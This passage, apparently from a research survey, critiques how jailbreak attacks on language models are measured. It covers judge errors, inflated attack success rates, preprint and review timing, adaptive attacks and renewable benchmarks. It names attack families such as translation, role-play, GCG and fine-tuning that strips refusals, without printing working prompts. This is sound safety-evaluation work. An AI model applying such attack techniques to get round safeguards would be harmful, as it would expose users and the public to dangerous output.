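By 2024, researchers had good evidence of exaggerated success rates. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. One example in the original paper appeared to give bomb-making instructions only because the authors had cut the response short.

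Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 60 requests, covering 17 jailbreaks and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. The judge from the original PAIR paper overrated them by 0.15, and those from HarmBench and StrongREJECT by about 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT's judge, but another team's judge, from HarmBench, did almost as well, so the case against keyword matching does not depend on trusting StrongREJECT's judge.

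StrongREJECT scores a response as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge sets "refused" to 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. It also rates the other two qualities, and those ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that agrees to help but writes nonsense therefore scores near zero.

Such responses are common because jailbreaks can make models less capable. To separate willingness from ability, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They saw the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. A keyword judge would detect the greater willingness but not the lower quality. Today's models are much more capable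 and may lose less ability under the same attacks.

Researchers kept using AdvBench after StrongREJECT came out, and StrongREJECT itself took about 10% of its 313 requests from AdvBench. StrongREJECT's judge also makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested it on responses that had failed in recognisable ways, such as rewording the request or misunderstanding it. The judge counted 11% to 39% of them as successes, depending on the type of failure. Their own method, which checks each response for specific facts and steps that an attacker would need, counted 4% to 9%. These are not exact error rates, because they used a language model to find the failed responses, and a few did contain some harmful information.

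Huang and colleagues also report that their best attack scored only about 30%, although earlier papers had claimed more than 90% for some methods. Part of this gap arises because their rate is the average share of required facts and steps in a response, not the share of requests that succeed. If every response contained three of ten required items, the score would be 30%, even though an older judging method might reasonably count every response as harmful. By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, the 30% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

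*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four newer judges in March 2026, using 6,642 human-labelled responses from four models and several attacks. It found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and that their mistakes accounted for part of many attacks' success. But the sample made the task unusually hard. The researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that most judges get right. For the main test, they also balanced the sample between harmful and harmless responses. The judges would probably do much better on the models' full set of responses.

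The sample still matters for success rates, because when an attack gets many attempts at a request, one wrongly flagged response is enough to count that request as a success. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses will report at least one success in 50 attempts for about 39% of requests, assuming its errors are independent and the model never gives a harmful response.

The researchers propose multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 50% would become 40%. This corrects for false successes but not for harmful responses the judge missed. They also offer a set of requests on which judges are more reliable. Using it could make results steadier but also narrow the test, because subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence and more likely to be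 excluded.

### What a reviewer could ask for instead

Suppose a team has a new attack that succeeds on 40% of requests under a carefully checked judge. A reviewer notices that an older attack reached 96% under keyword matching and asks for a comparison. The easiest response is to run keyword matching on the new attack too. If that gives 97%, the paper beats its baseline and becomes one more paper that reports the faulty measure. If it gives 70%, the new attack looks worse, even if the older one would succeed on only 3% of requests under the better judge.

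This example is hypothetical, but ICLR reviewers often complain about weak or missing baselines, and authors can address that complaint without improving the measure.

A reviewer could instead ask the team to score the older attack with the better judge, which keeps the comparison but replaces the faulty judge. This takes little work if the earlier authors saved the models' responses, and is still possible if they published their prompts. Otherwise the team has to rerun the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of success rates are often ambiguous and that released code often omits the calculation, so it can be difficult even to find out what the older success rate measured.

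Other requests would address the remaining problems. The estimates below assume an experiment the size of the one by Nguyen and colleagues, with 50 requests, eight attacks and three target models.

| Request | What it would reveal | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Score the saved final responses with a second judge | Whether the ranking depends on the judge | 1,200 automated judgements |
| Give unmodified requests as many attempts as the attack | How much the attack adds to simple repetition | 4,500 responses per model for 90 attempts |
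| Report success after 1, 10 and 90 attempts | Whether the attack is strong or only persistent | None, if the team saved every attempt and its score |
| Have three people label the final responses | How often the judge is wrong for each attack and model | About 30 hours of reading at 30 seconds per response |

All of this could fit into a two-week rebuttal, although the human labels would be hard to finish in time. They would cover only 50 responses for each combination of attack and model, which is enough to find a serious fault in the judge but not a small one.

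Some authors already do part of this. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence paper, found only moderate agreement between its judges and reported results under several of them. Readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge, though the judges can still share a mistake that only human labels would expose.

Creators of new benchmarks can also make it easier to leave the old ones. Huang and colleagues recommend that these creators publish results for a wide range of existing attacks. A later team could then use the new benchmark without going back to AdvBench for baselines.

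## What release on arXiv before review fixes in place

Other researchers can start using a benchmark before any reviewer has read it. Authors often post the paper on arXiv, a free archive that screens submissions only lightly, and release the requests and code at about the same time. Other groups download them, test their own models or attacks and publish the scores. The conference reviews arrive months later, when a change that would improve the benchmark may also make new scores impossible to compare with those already published.

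Early posting is common in machine learning. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that 1,934 of the 5,361 papers submitted to ICML in 2021 (36%) were on arXiv before the review process ended. No such figure appears to exist for safety benchmarks.

### What authors can still change

Authors can make some changes reviewers ask for, such as testing three more models or rewriting the introduction, without invalidating published scores. The benchmark's requests, judge and scoring rule are harder to change because they determine what a score means.

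| Part of the benchmark | Effect of changing it after others have used it |
|---|---|
| Text and claims | None on earlier scores |
| Extra target models | None on earlier scores |
| Extra attacks | Earlier scores stand, but conclusions drawn from them may not |
| Requests | Old and new scores cover different tests |
| Judge | Someone has to rescore the old responses, if anyone kept them |
| Scoring rule | Someone has to recalculate old scores from the individual judgements |

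If a reviewer points out that 10 of a benchmark's 100 requests are near-copies and the authors replace them, a model's attack success rate could move by up to 10 percentage points without any change in the model. Earlier users could compare results on the other 90 requests only if they had kept a separate result for each request.

The NeurIPS rule against changing data after the deadline makes requests even harder to replace. Bad requests are therefore easiest to fix before the preprint appears, when the authors have had the least outside criticism.

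### JailbreakBench's first two months

JailbreakBench shows how quickly other groups can adopt a benchmark. Chao and colleagues posted the first version in March 2024, and NeurIPS published the benchmark that December. In a later version of the paper, they list nine papers that used part of it within about two months of its release. Six used the requests, two used the stored jailbreak prompts and one used the judge's instructions. They also name Google's Gemini 1.5 report as an example of early use.

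The list comes from the benchmark's creators, who had an interest in showing its influence, and it does not show how heavily each paper relied on the benchmark. But these groups evidently did not wait for a conference to approve it. If the 2024 calendar was similar to 2026's, they chose the benchmark before its creators had seen any NeurIPS reviews.

The team then changed the benchmark's judge from Llama Guard to Llama-3-70B. In the first version, from March, the PAIR attack did slightly better against Vicuna than a fixed, hand-written prompt (82% versus 79%). In the published version, the hand-written prompt did much better (90% versus 69%). The new judge may not be the only reason, since the team could also have revised requests or rerun the attacks. Even so, a group that had copied the March figures into its own results table would have ranked these two attacks in the opposite order from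 the published benchmark.

JailbreakBench reduces this problem by storing the responses as well as the prompts, so anyone can rescore the responses with a new judge. That is impossible when the only record of a paper's results is a percentage.

Benchmarks can also reuse requests from earlier ones. JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Chao and colleagues checked that each request was distinct and that a model could fulfil it in text, which should have removed some of the faults in the older lists. A team that copied requests without checking them would copy the faults too.

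A safety benchmark may also release material that nobody can take back. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, found 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts in JailbreakBench's public files, 940 of them marked as successful, including phishing instructions and defamatory articles. The JailbreakBench paper discusses the ethics of releasing this material, but the download pages had no warning. Chao and colleagues, who created JailbreakBench, had shared the material with leading AI companies before release and argue that most of the information was already available through search engines.

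A conference's ethics reviewers would consider any danger only after the public release. The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines give the example of a child-safety dataset that seems to lack proper access controls, which a reviewer could refer to a specialist. If the dataset had been public for four months, adding controls would not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

### Which safety benchmarks researchers cite

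Chu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what correlates with the adoption of safety benchmarks. They looked for every benchmark released between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024 on jailbreaks, hallucination (confident but false output) or prompt injection (hidden instructions that divert a model from its task). They found 31 and compared them with 382 other papers on the same subjects from four reading lists kept by researchers.

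Citation rates did not differ significantly between benchmark papers and the other papers. However, 87% of the benchmark papers had an accessible code repository, compared with 44% of the others.

Two doctoral researchers then tried to run the code for each benchmark. They stopped if it still did not work after four hours, and when their results differed, the study used the better one. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. Converted to whole numbers, the study's percentages give this breakdown:

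| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No code to run | 7 |

The 39% is a share of all 31 benchmarks, including the seven with no code. Of the 24 with code, half ran without changes. Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of benchmark repositories need changes, but that figure is too high because it includes the benchmarks with no code.

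These repairs can undermine the comparisons that a shared benchmark is meant to allow. Six of the 27 public repositories had problems with the version of OpenAI's software library they relied on. One of the two testers fixed such problems by rewriting the affected code, while the other added code to make the old commands work. Two research groups could differ in the same way and still report results under the same benchmark name. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much the repairs changed any scores, so this risk is plausible but undemonstrated.

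To study adoption, they counted citations per day since release, leaving out authors' citations of their own work. They call this citation density. Dividing by time stops older papers from looking more popular just because they have had longer to collect citations. The main results were:

| Feature of the benchmark | Link with citation density |
|---|---|
| Highest h-index among the authors | Strong positive correlation (0.71) |
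| Code that ran, compared with no accessible code | Significantly higher (p = 0.004) |
| Code that ran only after changes, compared with no accessible code | No significant difference |
| Publication status | No significant difference (p = 0.072) |
| Coding standards and maintenance | No significant correlation |

An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have each received at least 20 citations. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if there were no link, and the study treats anything below 0.05 as significant.

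The correlation with the h-index does not show that fame makes people adopt a benchmark, because well-known researchers may also build better benchmarks, have more money to test them or choose more popular subjects. Chu and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Whatever the explanation, if a well-known author's benchmark attracts users quickly, its first version will be especially hard to change later.

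The result for working code is also limited to a comparison between benchmarks whose code ran and those with no accessible code. The study found no significant difference between benchmarks whose code ran and those whose code failed, but only three were in the latter group, so it had little chance of detecting one.

### Why the missing link with publication proves little

Citations are a weak measure of use. A paper may cite a benchmark only to explain why it did not use it. Chao and colleagues, for example, cite PromptBench, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM mainly to explain how JailbreakBench differs from them. A company can also test every new model on a benchmark without ever publishing a paper that cites it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that no central record of use exists. They counted both citations and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, but the two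 were only moderately correlated (0.47).

Even if citations were a perfect measure, 31 benchmarks would be too few to rule out a link with publication. The study divided them into three groups: those from leading conferences, those from other conferences, and workshop papers and preprints. A rough calculation for two groups shows how large a difference would have to be. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the averages must differ by about:

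2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 15 published and 16 unpublished benchmarks, the result is about one standard deviation, which is a very large difference. If acceptance raised citations by a smaller but still useful amount, the study would probably miss it. Chu and colleagues checked whether they had enough data to compare benchmarks with other papers, but that check does not cover publication status.

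The study recorded each benchmark's publication status on 1 November 2024, but 19 of the 30 benchmarks with known release dates had come out that year, and some were probably still under review. SORRY-Bench, for example, appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and at ICLR in 2025, so it would have counted as unpublished. For published benchmarks, citation density also combines the periods before and after acceptance.

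A better study would track each benchmark's monthly citations and check whether they rose after acceptance, compared with similar benchmarks that a conference rejected. It would still measure only how acceptance affects a paper's popularity, because reviewers could make a benchmark much more accurate without increasing its citations.

### The race to post first

Authors may release a benchmark early because they fear another team will publish the same idea. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 researchers, mostly academics, about preprints in AI and human-computer interaction. Several described a preprint as a dated record of who had an idea first. One recalled two very similar papers appearing on arXiv two days apart. Another said researchers used to spend a year on a good problem, but now had to look for easier ones or work fast.

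Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the study did not focus on safety benchmarks. But teams building those benchmarks may feel the same pressure, because a new attack or a new kind of product gives many of them the same idea at once.

Conferences try to limit the damage with rules on concurrent work. Authors do not have to compare their paper with one that appeared shortly before the deadline, and reviewers should not reject it for resembling that paper. How recent the other paper must be varies by conference and year. An older paper counts as earlier work, and at ICLR, complaints about originality are more closely associated with low scores than any other criticism is.

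Suppose two teams build similar tests for AI agents. The first posts its benchmark in January after checking the judge on 100 responses. The second spends three more months collecting several thousand human labels, and both submit in May. A rule on concurrent work might protect the second team from a reviewer who calls its paper unoriginal, but it cannot make researchers switch if they have already run their models on the January benchmark. The less thoroughly checked benchmark could become the standard even if the conference accepts both.

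The claim that competition makes safety benchmarks less careful is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured the effect. SORRY-Bench is a counterexample, because its human labelling was complete before the first preprint.

### Reviewers who already know the authors

A preprint also weakens anonymous review because it carries the authors' names. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers in 2021, and 36% of the 753 who answered said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. The true share is uncertain because only 16% of reviewers replied and some who had searched may not have admitted it.

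Some reviewers already know a paper without searching for it. Rastogi and colleagues also asked the ICML reviewers whether they had come across their assigned papers before, outside the review process. For papers on arXiv, they had in 8.4% of cases. If each of four reviewers independently has that chance of knowing a paper, at least one will know it about 30% of the time. At EC, a smaller conference on economics and computing, the researchers instead asked reviewers about preprints in their area that they were not reviewing, and reviewers had seen them in 20.5% of cases. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people in a smaller field are more likely to know one another's work, which may apply to jailbreak research too.

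Benchmarks may be unusually easy to recognise, because other papers refer to them by name. Once nine papers have used JailbreakBench, a reviewer who works on jailbreaks could well know who made it. Renaming it for submission would help only until the reviewer recognised the requests in it.

NeurIPS told reviewers on its 2026 benchmark track not to try to identify authors, and gave searching arXiv as an example of a violation. The rule does not cover what a reviewer already knows. It is also hard to follow perfectly, because a reviewer who checks a benchmark's originality has to search for similar work and may find the same paper with its authors' names on it.

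According to Rastogi and colleagues, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences, used to bar authors from posting or updating a preprint from a month before the submission deadline until the end of review. A researcher interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that the ACL had recently dropped this rule and that his group now posts papers before acceptance. The rule kept some authors' names hidden from reviewers, but it also gave authors a reason to post before the ban began, when their benchmark was less developed. Its removal matters for AI safety because many safety datasets appear at language-processing conferences.

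Even without a preprint, authors are not completely anonymous. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether a language model could narrow down a list of possible authors using only the paper. The model kept the real author on its shortened list in 84.1% of cases when the other candidates worked in unrelated fields. This is an easy version of the task because the model was given a list that already included the real author.

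It is less clear whether a known name changes the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied ICLR papers with scores near the acceptance line. Among papers with equal scores, the acceptance rate was lower for those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution, by 3.4 percentage points if a preprint had appeared before the decision and by 0.2 points if it had not. This fits the idea that area chairs favor well-known institutions in close cases. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, the chair may not have seen it, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe the pattern as suggestive.

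Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found less cause for concern in ICLR papers submitted between 2018 and 2022. They estimated that posting before review may slightly affect a paper's chances of acceptance, and found that this effect did not differ significantly between authors from higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions. The two studies cover different years, and Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at borderline papers, where a small preference is most likely to matter.

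Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, report that ICLR accepted papers on arXiv at a higher rate than other papers. This comparison can mislead because it includes papers posted after submission. Some authors post only once they know that the conference has accepted their work, so in those cases acceptance led to the preprint.

### The case for posting early

The main argument for posting early is speed. A benchmark submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 and kept private would have reached other researchers in late September at the earliest, and much later if it was rejected. A preprint lets people test defences while the models in its results table are still fairly new.

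Posting also protects useful work from a bad decision. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 papers submitted to ICML in 2023. Over the next 16 months, 22 of them received more than 150 citations each, including seven that were rejected or withdrawn. Some of the seven may have appeared at another conference by then, and a high citation count doesn't prove a paper is good. But other researchers found a use for work that had not got through review at ICML.

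Early users have to run the benchmark, so they can find faults that reviewers miss. A team that scores 5,000 responses will probably notice if the judge keeps counting refusals as harmful answers.

JailbreakBench corrected at least one small error in public. Its first version stated that HarmBench had not released its jailbreak prompts. A footnote in a later version corrects this, and the paper thanks the HarmBench team for feedback on earlier drafts. The paper does not identify who found the error, but the HarmBench team would have been well placed to notice it, and the correction could have happened without a conference reviewer.

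Public criticism works only if the authors act on it and users move to the corrected version. Researchers have pointed out the duplicates in AdvBench for years, yet new papers still use it. Old versions can also remain easy to find. One professor interviewed by Zhou and colleagues complained that Google Scholar favours the arXiv copy of a paper over the published one. Another said some authors prefer their original arXiv version to the one they revised for reviewers.

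Authors can keep much of the speed of early release and avoid some of its problems by settling the requests and the judge before they post and adding extra models later. Xie and colleagues nearly did this with SORRY-Bench but dropped one of the 45 topics after posting, which could change a model's score by at most about two percentage points. Anyone who kept the results for each topic can recalculate the old score in a few minutes, provided their paper makes clear which version they used.

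## What a fixed test measures once new attacks appear

Even a benchmark with sound requests and a reliable judge can become misleading after its release, because its attacks stay the same. If a team submits a benchmark to NeurIPS in May, its attacks are at least seven months old by the conference in December, and anyone who has read the preprint has had time to prepare for them. A developer can train a model to refuse the published prompts, and a researcher can adjust a new defence until those prompts stop working. A low attack success rate may then reflect resistance only to known attacks.

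Instead of using the published prompts, real attackers can study a defence and design an attack to beat it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A fixed test's prompts and attacks do not change after release, so it cannot include adaptive attacks on defences developed later.

### One defence under old and new attacks

Suppose a benchmark stores the prompts that one attack produced for 100 harmful requests, and a team uses those prompts to test a new defence. The numbers below are invented.

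| Test | Requests on which the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Stored prompts, no defence | 60 |
| Stored prompts, with the defence | 4 |
| Same attack, run again on the defended model | 22 |
| New attack published six months later | 35 |
| Adaptive attack designed for this defence | 55 |

The team could truthfully report that its defence cut the success rate on the stored prompts from 60% to 4%, but the attack had generated those prompts against the undefended model. When the attack can revise its prompts in response to the defence, it succeeds on 22 requests. An attacker who studies the defence first succeeds on 55.

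The defence may still be useful. To find out, the team would need to know how often an equally determined attacker would succeed against the undefended model. If that attacker would succeed on 90 requests without the defence and 55 with it, the defence prevents 35 successes. The team can't get either number from the stored prompts.

If B is the set of attacks in a benchmark and M is the model under test, then, leaving aside the judge's mistakes:

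highest ASR(A, M) for any A in B ≤ highest ASR(A, M) for any possible A

The strongest attack's result in the benchmark is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Adding an attack can raise this limit, as the fourth attack in JailbreakBench did for Llama-2, but can never lower it. An average over attacks is less useful because an author can lower it by adding weak attacks.

Good results against known attacks can be hard to interpret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses to the reworked requests than to the originals.

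Those three models may be robust, or they may have refused because they recognised the form of a familiar jailbreak, in which case an unfamiliar one might still work. Maple and colleagues also say that the models may have misunderstood the reworked requests or the automated judge may have made mistakes, and that the results need further investigation.

A defence can also score well because it resembles the judge. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that filters a model's responses with software similar to the benchmark's judge. It blocks the responses the judge would have flagged, so its score could be nearly perfect even though harmful responses the judge would have missed still reach the user.

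### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. ICLR 2018 accepted several papers that proposed defences. Around the same time, other researchers showed that these defences failed against attacks designed for them. The reviewers had not noticed that the tests in the papers were too weak.

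*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and colleagues, then offered common guidance on testing defences. Before making recommendations, the paper discusses reasons to run such tests. One is to stop a real attacker, in which case it matters who that attacker is, what harm they could do and how they would do it. Another is to measure scientific progress, since small changes that hardly affect people can reduce a classifier to guessing.

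Many evaluations of defences still lacked rigour after this guidance, according to a 2025 paper by Rando and colleagues, which added that even the problem of small changes to images remained largely unsolved. Other work published that year found that some language-model defences were less robust to adaptive attacks than their original evaluations had suggested.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, ICLR 2025) examines defences meant to survive fine-tuning, further training that can remove a model's refusals. Such defences matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. Several case studies in the paper show that these defences are extremely difficult to evaluate, and that evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

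According to Rando and colleagues, testing is harder when the attacker can alter the model itself, partly because the tester has to choose many more settings. An attack may fail because the tester chose them badly, which makes the defence look more effective than it is.

Qi and colleagues advise authors to limit their claims to a narrow, well-defined kind of attacker and to test that case rigorously. For example, a paper might claim that a safeguard survives one kind of fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples, rather than that it is permanent. The narrower claim is more reliable but may look less impressive to a reviewer.

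Carlini is an author of the 2019 guidance and of both 2025 papers, so they are not three independent opinions. But their central evidence depends less on who wrote it, because other researchers can check whether an attack breaks a defence.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate in language models than in image classifiers. The main differences for testing are:

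| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Success for the attacker | A wrong label | A harmful response, which somebody has to judge |
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by a small fixed amount | Any text, and sometimes the model itself |
| Search for strong attacks | Automated and effective | Inefficient when automated, so often left to skilled people |
| What a defence must preserve | Accuracy on a test set | Usefulness for almost any task |
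| Repeating the test | Researchers usually know which model they have | Companies may change a model without notice |

The limit on pixel changes let researchers compare defences under the same rule. A classifier that failed within the limit was clearly not robust, even though the limit didn't cover everything a real attacker might do. Jailbreaks have no similar limit, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever prompt produced it.

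The difference in search methods is especially important for defence papers. An automated search could usually find close to the worst case for images, but a failed search for text attacks may only mean that the search was poor. Rando and colleagues reported in early 2025 that people still found stronger attacks than software did. AI systems have become much more capable since then and may have narrowed that gap.

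Some researchers think preventing jailbreaks should be easier than defending image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that it is difficult even to define what the model must never write, because an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They also acknowledge that the field's troubles could be read more favourably, as a sign that researchers have moved on from artificial problems to real ones.

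These difficulties affect what a reviewer can reasonably request. If the reviewer of a defence paper asks for results on a benchmark's stored prompts, the authors can probably supply them within a day. An adaptive attack takes expertise and time, and the authors have little incentive to make it strong, because a successful attack would undermine their paper. An independent team would have more incentive to make it strong, but a two-week rebuttal leaves little time to find one. How often reviewers of safety papers ask for adaptive attacks is unknown.

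### The argument over jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post in ICLR's blog-post track, Javier Rando argues against publishing as many jailbreak papers as possible, even if new attacks keep exposing weaknesses that old tests miss. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for higher accuracy. He thinks too many authors now compete for slightly higher attack success rates instead of explaining how a model's safeguards fail.

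Rando distinguishes between finding a new vulnerability and finding a better way to exploit a known one. He argues that conferences should accept papers that break a defence thought to be robust or attack a new kind of system, such as AI agents, but not papers that offer another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, since researchers already know that both approaches can work. He is equally sceptical of papers that slightly alter an attack to get around a patch, because patches are known to leave the underlying weakness in place.

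As evidence, Rando points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG attack, not its slightly improved successors. This suggests that the later papers had little practical effect, but it could also be another case of authors keeping an old baseline for comparison even if a better attack exists.

Rando also reports that some colleagues defend incremental papers because they bring people into the field and build knowledge that could eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. Other colleagues say that authors are poor judges of their own impact, so reviewers should help decide which projects are worthwhile. He accepts that too, and suggests asking colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still an idea.

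Another argument for accepting more attack papers is that benchmarks draw on them. Maple and colleagues select attacks from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions rather than inventing their own, so a steady supply gives them more to choose from. But a small variation on a known attack may add little to a test that already covers that type, and researchers could share it online without a conference paper.

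Rando's rule would probably have admitted the attack that succeeded against Llama-2 in JailbreakBench, because that model had looked robust in earlier results. It would exclude a paper that raised the success rate against Vicuna from 90% to 93% with a new role-play. Many papers would fall between these cases, and reviewers often disagree about novelty. Rando does not estimate how many papers his rule would exclude.

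Rando and colleagues propose a more flexible standard, under which authors state whether they are exposing a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. If a paper exposes a security problem, reviewers could tolerate an imprecise definition of harm as long as the danger is clear and immediate. If it aims to advance understanding, they should expect a narrow problem that others can study rigorously. An incremental attack could still meet the standard if it answered a well-defined question.

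### Open leaderboards and stored prompts

An open leaderboard can add attacks after the paper is published. In principle, this fixes the timing problem, as long as researchers keep submitting attacks and someone keeps processing them.

JailbreakBench splits this work between its creators and the teams that submit attacks. According to the instructions from Chao and colleagues, a team with a new attack must supply prompts for the benchmark's 100 harmful requests against both Vicuna and Llama-2. Results for the two older GPT models are optional. The team runs the evaluation and uploads the results, while the creators handle submissions and approve the code for new defences.

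JailbreakBench's fixed test keeps entries comparable, but it ties even a new attack to models from 2023. In mid-2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the JailbreakBench code as about a year old and the latest packaged release as about two years old. The index had not refreshed its data for ten months, so it could have missed later changes. Changes to the code also don't show when anyone last added a result to the leaderboard.

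*HarmBench* also appears to be out of date. On its release in 2024, it compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. According to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, more attacks, target models and harmful requests were due "over the next few weeks", but the last news item in that copy is from 26 February 2024. The copy belongs to another research group and may lack later updates.

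HarmBench no longer seems to be actively developed. SourcePulse's May 2026 listing for *HarmBench* dates the last code change to a year earlier and labels the project's responsiveness "Inactive". In *Expanding HarmBench*, Casey Wagner, writing as racinkc1 (2025), gave a second-hand account that a member of the HarmBench team had said no follow-up was planned but had welcomed others to extend the work. Some people are still interested in the project, since 28 users starred it in the month before SourcePulse's listing.

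Stored prompts need much less upkeep than a leaderboard and are useful for checking whether a model still fails in a known way. But prompts written for Llama-2 may fail on a newer model simply because they transfer poorly.

### Renewable and hidden tests

A renewable benchmark replaces its prompts regularly. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) introduced JBDistill, a method that automates most of this work. For its main version, they ran four existing attacks with 200 HarmBench requests against four small open models, which served as practice models. Software then selected the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most practice models. Every model under test receives the same prompts, which makes the comparison fair. Researchers can produce a new edition by adding newer attacks or practice models and running the process again.

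The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across ten test models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's original requests. Adding more attacks to the process raised the average, which somewhat supports the view that benchmarks benefit from a supply of new attacks.

A stronger set of attacks was not always better at telling models apart, however. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals around their success rates did not overlap. Ten models make 45 pairs, and their percentages imply these results:

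| Prompts | Average success rate | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|
| Original HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 of 45 |
| The 500 most successful prompts | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |
| Successful prompts spread evenly across the requests | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |

When most prompts work on most models, the scores bunch near the top. The most successful prompts also covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Spreading the prompts evenly across the requests restored full coverage but lowered average success somewhat.

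Rankings seem fairly stable when the prompts change. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new edition without any of the first edition's prompts, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. But both editions used the same kinds of attacks. A later edition with new kinds of attacks could change the rankings more, and its success rates would not be comparable with those of earlier editions.

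JBDistill is also a fixed test between editions. One of its test models, Llama-3-8B-RR, has a defence that redirects internal representations of harmful content. It scored 7.0%, while three other models scored above 90%. Yet Rando and colleagues cite studies in which defences of this general type did not reliably prevent harmful responses. The low score may therefore reflect which attacks JBDistill used. Zhang and colleagues say their method does not replace red-teaming.

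*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends treating security benchmarks like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases change. Statisticians can connect an old basket to a new one by pricing both in the same month. Benchmark maintainers could run the old and new editions on the same models, though this would double the testing for that round, and some old scores still could not be converted.

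MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, issues regular releases but keeps part of the test secret. Maple and colleagues keep the exact attacks and prompts private so developers cannot train on them, but let authorised auditors inspect the evidence. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, so they have to trust MLCommons and its reviewers. Secrecy also does not make the test adaptive, because nobody revises an attack in response to a model's answers.

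The MLCommons releases illustrate how updating a benchmark can invalidate comparisons between versions. Attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from text models by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed. For the three smaller models in version 1.0, the average increase was still about 21 points.

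The remedies also differ in whether the people who maintain the test can publish that work. The answers below about publication are inferences from the conference rules, which reward new insights more than maintenance.

| Remedy | Who does the upkeep | Can they publish it? | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open leaderboard | Attack authors submit results, and the creators process them | The attack, yes; processing entries, probably not | Good while models and rules stay the same |
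| Stored prompts | Attack authors upload them, and the creators keep them available | Usually as part of the attack paper | Exact for prompts, but judges and settings must also match |
| Renewable benchmark | Anyone who reruns the process | The method, yes; a routine new edition, probably not | Rankings may hold, but success rates change |
| Hidden test from a standing body | Its staff and members | In its own reports, without needing a conference | Good within a release, poor between releases |

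An academic team therefore has more incentive to launch a new benchmark than to maintain an old one. A conference might still accept a paper on a new edition of an old benchmark if it overturned an important ranking, but MLCommons can release even routine updates itself.

### Measuring an attacker's effort

Testers can also measure how much work it takes to break a model, which allows them to adapt to each defence. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that testers had eventually broken every leading model they tried. If they had recorded only whether they succeeded, all the models would have looked equally weak. But the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a large practical improvement.

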